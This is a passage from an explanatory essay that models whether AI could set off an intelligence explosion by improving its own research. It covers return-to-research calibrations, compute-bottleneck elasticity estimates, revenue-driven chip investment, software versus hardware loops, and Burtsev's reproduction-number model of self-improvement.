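d + s × m × n > 1

As long as d is below one, this is the same as

s/(1 − d) × m × n > 1

The fraction s/(1 − d) is the return to research. It measures how much efficiency a company gains in the long run from 1 per cent more research effort, after allowing for the growing difficulty. Nobody can observe s and d directly, but past growth rates reveal the fraction. If efficiency grows steadily at a rate g(A), discovery has to grow at that rate too. With research effort growing at g(R), this means

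s × g(R) + d × g(A) = g(A)

so the return to research is g(A)/g(R). The five doublings of chip density for each doubling of research effort were a rough estimate of the same quantity for chips.

### The calibration of September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort has also tripled every year, since AI companies' staff and chips both grew at about that rate, so the return is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. They set n to 6.5, the slope of the ECI against training compute, assuming that better algorithms raise ability as much as more compute does.

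The loop therefore sustains itself if m is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. On the ECI scale, each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

Their estimate of the actual figure is about 9 per cent. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, nobody had shown that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln 4/16, or about 0.09 per point. The whole product is

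1 × (ln 4/16) × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

An advance that doubles algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, which raises research effort by 48 per cent. For the loop to sustain itself, research effort would have to rise by 100 per cent. Over the full 16 points, the staff would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive. Anthropic's October polls include gains of that size, but for a later model that is probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

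All three inputs could be badly wrong. Estimates of the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of developing a model. The growth of research effort is partly a guess, because AI companies don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. If AI labour has lately grown as fast as OpenAI's figures suggest, total effort may have more than tripled in a year, and the return to research would be lower. The slope of 6.5 may be too high, for the reasons that apply to any comparison of old and new models.

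The estimate of m is the weakest. It relies on people's opinions of their own productivity, and those people were describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Claude Opus 4.8. Also, making researchers four times as productive does not quadruple research effort if experiments also need chips. One estimate from 2024 put salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model.

But the gain per point has probably been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped them. An average over 16 points can obscure this increase. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

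| Assumption | Product |
|---|---|
| As in the calibration | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Staff became twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| Staff provide only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points | 1.13 |

The calibration leans towards a loop that was not yet strong enough, but plausible changes put the product on either side of one.

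Cunningham and colleagues also give a way to find m without relying on people's own estimates of their productivity. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, m equals γ multiplied by the share of the budget that pays for running AI researchers. Here γ is the exponent that converts a gain in AI ability into an equivalent quantity of AI labour. With γ at 0.3, the loop would sustain itself once the budget share passed 51 per cent. With γ at 0.15, the share would have to exceed 100 per cent, which is impossible. No AI company has published this share.

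The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the input most worth measuring. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurred in none of the slowest-growing fifth of cases and in 85 per cent of the fastest-growing fifth. He calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent.

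### If AI did all of the research

The product also depends on how much of the research AI does. If AI did all of it, an algorithm twice as efficient would let the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers. Research effort would then rise at least as fast as efficiency, so the return to research would only have to be above one for the improvement to feed itself.

Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated returns between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If the return stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

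Many things could hinder AI from speeding up its own improvement. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains how people infer an explosion from past growth rates, and its title gives one reason for caution. AI companies' staff have grown two- or threefold a year, but a company that automated its research might get a thousand times as many researchers in a few months. Most of them would have to wait whenever one experiment depended on the result of another.

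The past growth rates also come from years when companies bought chips as fast as they hired people. Nobody has observed what happens when a company has a thousand times the researchers and the same chips.

### Whether more researchers would need more chips

Researchers could adapt to a shortage of chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Or extra thinking might soon become useless because ideas always need testing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which is closer to the truth, using spending data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek that cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024.

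The elasticity of substitution between research compute and human labour can be estimated from how companies respond to prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company will probably use more of it per employee. If compute's share of the budget rises as a result, compute is replacing labour and the elasticity is above one. If the share falls because the company uses only a little more compute, it needs both and the elasticity is below one.

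In the first version, the elasticity is 2.58. If the price of computing halved relative to wages, a company would use about six times as much computing per employee. With an elasticity that high, AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips, and an explosion would be possible if the return to research were above one.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. Methods that work on a small model often fail on a large one, so researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current model. Those models have grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. The companies kept paying for experiments anyway, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable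 from zero.

At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments. Better algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the final training run by the same proportion. An explosion on fixed hardware would then require d above one, so that each discovery made later ones easier by enough to keep growth accelerating. In that case a fixed number of human researchers would cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

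The same 27 observations are consistent with an explosion or practically rule it out, depending on whether AI research needs compute or large experiments. Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The researchers had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. At OpenAI, the true ratio in 2024 seems to have been many times higher. This error matters only if the ratio changed over time. The assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it holds constant the number of large experiments a company could run. That estimate therefore reflects only changes in the number of employees.

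The truth may lie between the two versions. Researchers already use very small tests to predict how some methods will work at full size. If a test a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. This would greatly raise the limit on what extra researchers can achieve, but the limit would remain unless AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests.

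### Revenue buys chips

The hardware argument allows the number of chips to grow. A more capable model earns its developer more money, the developer spends it on chips, and the chips make the next model more capable. This investment loop could keep AI progress going even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone.

Cunningham and colleagues combine the loops in a condition that they credit to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Growth accelerates if three parts add up to more than one:

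1. the software loop, in which better algorithms make the AI more able and the AI finds more algorithms;
2. a training loop, in which revenue pays for more training compute and data, which raise ability directly;
3. a research loop, in which revenue pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, who find better algorithms.

The condition assumes that when a company's revenue rises by 1 per cent, the amount of chips and data it adds each year also rises by 1 per cent. Let q be the percentage by which revenue rises when ability rises by 1 per cent. If we leave out data, the training part is q × 6.5, and the research part is that number multiplied by the return to research and by the share of research effort that comes from computing.

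Suppose that revenue rises tenfold with every 15 ECI points, which is about a year's progress at the recent rate. The training part alone is then

(ln 10/15) × 6.5 ≈ 1

Doubling training compute adds 4.5 points, those points double revenue, and the doubled revenue buys chips twice as fast. Growth would continue at a constant rate even if algorithms didn't improve, and would accelerate if they did.

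A tenfold rise in revenue in a year is not absurd, since Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, but AI companies' revenue has more typically tripled each year. With a threefold rise per 15 points, the training part falls to 0.48. If staff provide a third of research effort and computing the other two-thirds, the software part is 0.19 and the research part 0.32. The sum is 0.98, which is too close to one to tell whether the three loops are strong enough together, given how rough the inputs are. But they could be, even if each was far too weak alone.

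Neither result is good evidence of acceleration. A company's revenue also grows because it hires salespeople, builds new products and reaches customers who had not tried the old ones, so attributing all of the growth to ability makes q too large. A company whose model is five points ahead can also take revenue from its rivals, but if every company's model gains five points, none of them gets that advantage.

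Chip prices also rise when every AI company has more to spend. If a company's revenue triples while the price of computing rises by half, it can buy only twice as much. New chip factories take years to build, so the feedback loop can't run as fast as revenue comes in.

The loop is weaker still for the economy as a whole. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. AI companies can grow much faster than this by taking a larger share of what people already spend, but they can't keep increasing that share forever.

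In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the result means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it. The simulation starts from fully automated software research, which AI companies have not achieved.

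Progress could speed up a great deal even without a feedback loop this strong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, because the number of researchers grows only that fast. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will grow at a rate closer to the AI's. The acceleration would last only as long as people kept building chips and improving algorithms at the present speed.

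### Software, chip design and chip production

In 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg examined how a takeoff would depend on whether software or hardware came last. If developers have to wait for hardware, the first human-level AI will need one of the most expensive computers in the world, and nobody will be able to run many copies. If they have to wait for software, there will be a hardware overhang, and the takeoff will be faster and come with less warning.

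Once AI exists, hardware and software can both improve through feedback. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or helps produce more chips. Forethought expects AI to take over the work in that order, and each loop has a longer delay than the one before.

| Loop | Usual delay in one round | Known limits |
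|---|---|---|
| Software | Weeks to months, to train or improve a model | What existing chips can do with perfect software, which nobody knows |
| Chip technology | A year or more, to design, make and test a chip | Roughly 200 times the energy efficiency of 2023 chips, for the present kind of chip |
| Chip production | Up to five years, to build a factory | Energy and materials, which could support a vast expansion |

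The software loop is the fastest, but it may also be the first to stop producing gains. Kernels can be improved only up to a fixed limit, and elsewhere Amdahl's law applies: if AI makes one of two equally costly stages of training almost free, the total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others.

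They also think AI might improve faster only in a narrow range of work. A system can practise endlessly on tasks that a computer can check, such as making a training program faster, and become superhuman at them. This could keep the software loop going for a while without making the system much better at medicine or at judging which research is worth doing, in which case it would not become a superintelligence.

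Any estimate of how far the software loop might go is guesswork. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated that an AI able to do all AI research would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten.

The chip-technology loop has the best record, with five doublings for each doubling of effort. But that rate may not continue, because much of the progress came from making transistors smaller, which is becoming harder as they approach the size of molecules.

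Chip production is the slowest of the feedback loops, though it has the most room to grow. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates five to 20 years for the loops outside software and perhaps a few months for the software loop. It argues that the case for acceleration is stronger than most people think, because the slower loops could still transform the world if the software loop failed.

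The loops can also help each other. A burst of software progress might end after a year but still leave behind AI that designs better chips and runs factories with fewer people. Each later increase in hardware would let software researchers run more experiments. A rapid start followed by several years of slower growth is therefore as plausible as one continuous explosion.

### How delay limits the pace

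A loop above one can still be slow if each round takes a long time. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = (gain × share that survives)/hardening

The gain is how much a small improvement in the AI could raise the productivity of later research. Only part of this gain is realised, because some of the AI's ideas fail in testing or wait for a person to approve them. Hardening is how much the same improvement adds to the difficulty of the next one. R is the realised gain divided by the hardening. If an improvement could raise productivity by 8 per cent, three-quarters of that gain is realised, and the next improvement becomes 4 per cent harder, then R is 6/4, or 1.5. Improvements grow from one round to the next if R is above one and shrink towards zero if it is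 below one.

A company's improvements can't grow more than R-fold per round, however much computing it has. With R at 1.5 and half a year between an improvement and its effect on later research, the limit is 2.25-fold a year. More chips and staff speed up progress towards this limit, but in Burtsev's basic model they don't change R or the delay. To exceed the limit, the company has to shorten the delay or raise R.

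R also changes over time. In Burtsev's model, hardening increases as researchers use up what a given approach can offer, so R eventually falls below one and the burst ends, though a new approach can start another.

Burtsev ran the model with a delay of half a year and different gains. He chose the other numbers so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 if there were no feedback, in line with a survey of experts. The starting values of R below follow from his formula.

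| Gain | R at the start | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These dates are illustrations, since nobody has measured the gain, and Burtsev simply chose where on his scale to put human-level AI and superintelligence. The pattern is more useful. Feedback shortens the second step much more than the first, because it has had longer to build up. Even in the second row, where R never reaches one, superintelligence comes 22 years earlier than it would without feedback.

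In the model, hardware limits what a company can run. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI. Hardware causes no delay if the world has eight times the computing power it needs when human-level AI arrives, but if it has only twice what it needs, software gets ahead of hardware and further progress has to wait for new data centres.

He also finds that several companies can form a feedback loop together even when none has one alone. If each learns from the others' papers, products and former employees, one company's improvement can help its rivals improve, and their progress can then help the first company. A calculation for a single company, like the one with Anthropic's figures, could therefore miss part of the feedback.

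### A faster pace is not proof of a loop above one

In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its own pace of progress, but by November it had declared that its threshold for a doubling had been met, in line with METR's estimate.

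A doubled pace is what one would expect from a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself. If the product in the test is P, and P stays below one, feedback eventually multiplies the growth that comes from extra staff and chips by

1/(1 − P)

This is the same sum as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. At the calibrated P of 0.56, the pace rises 2.3-fold and then stays there, as long as staff and chips keep growing as before.

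A product above one might be just as hard to recognise. Burtsev shows that when R has only just passed one, improvements build on each other so slowly that the result looks like ordinary progress. To tell the difference, a company would have to measure how much each generation of AI adds to the research on the next, and how much harder that research has become. The most direct test would be to stop adding staff and chips and see whether progress still sped up, but a company that did this would risk falling behind competitors.
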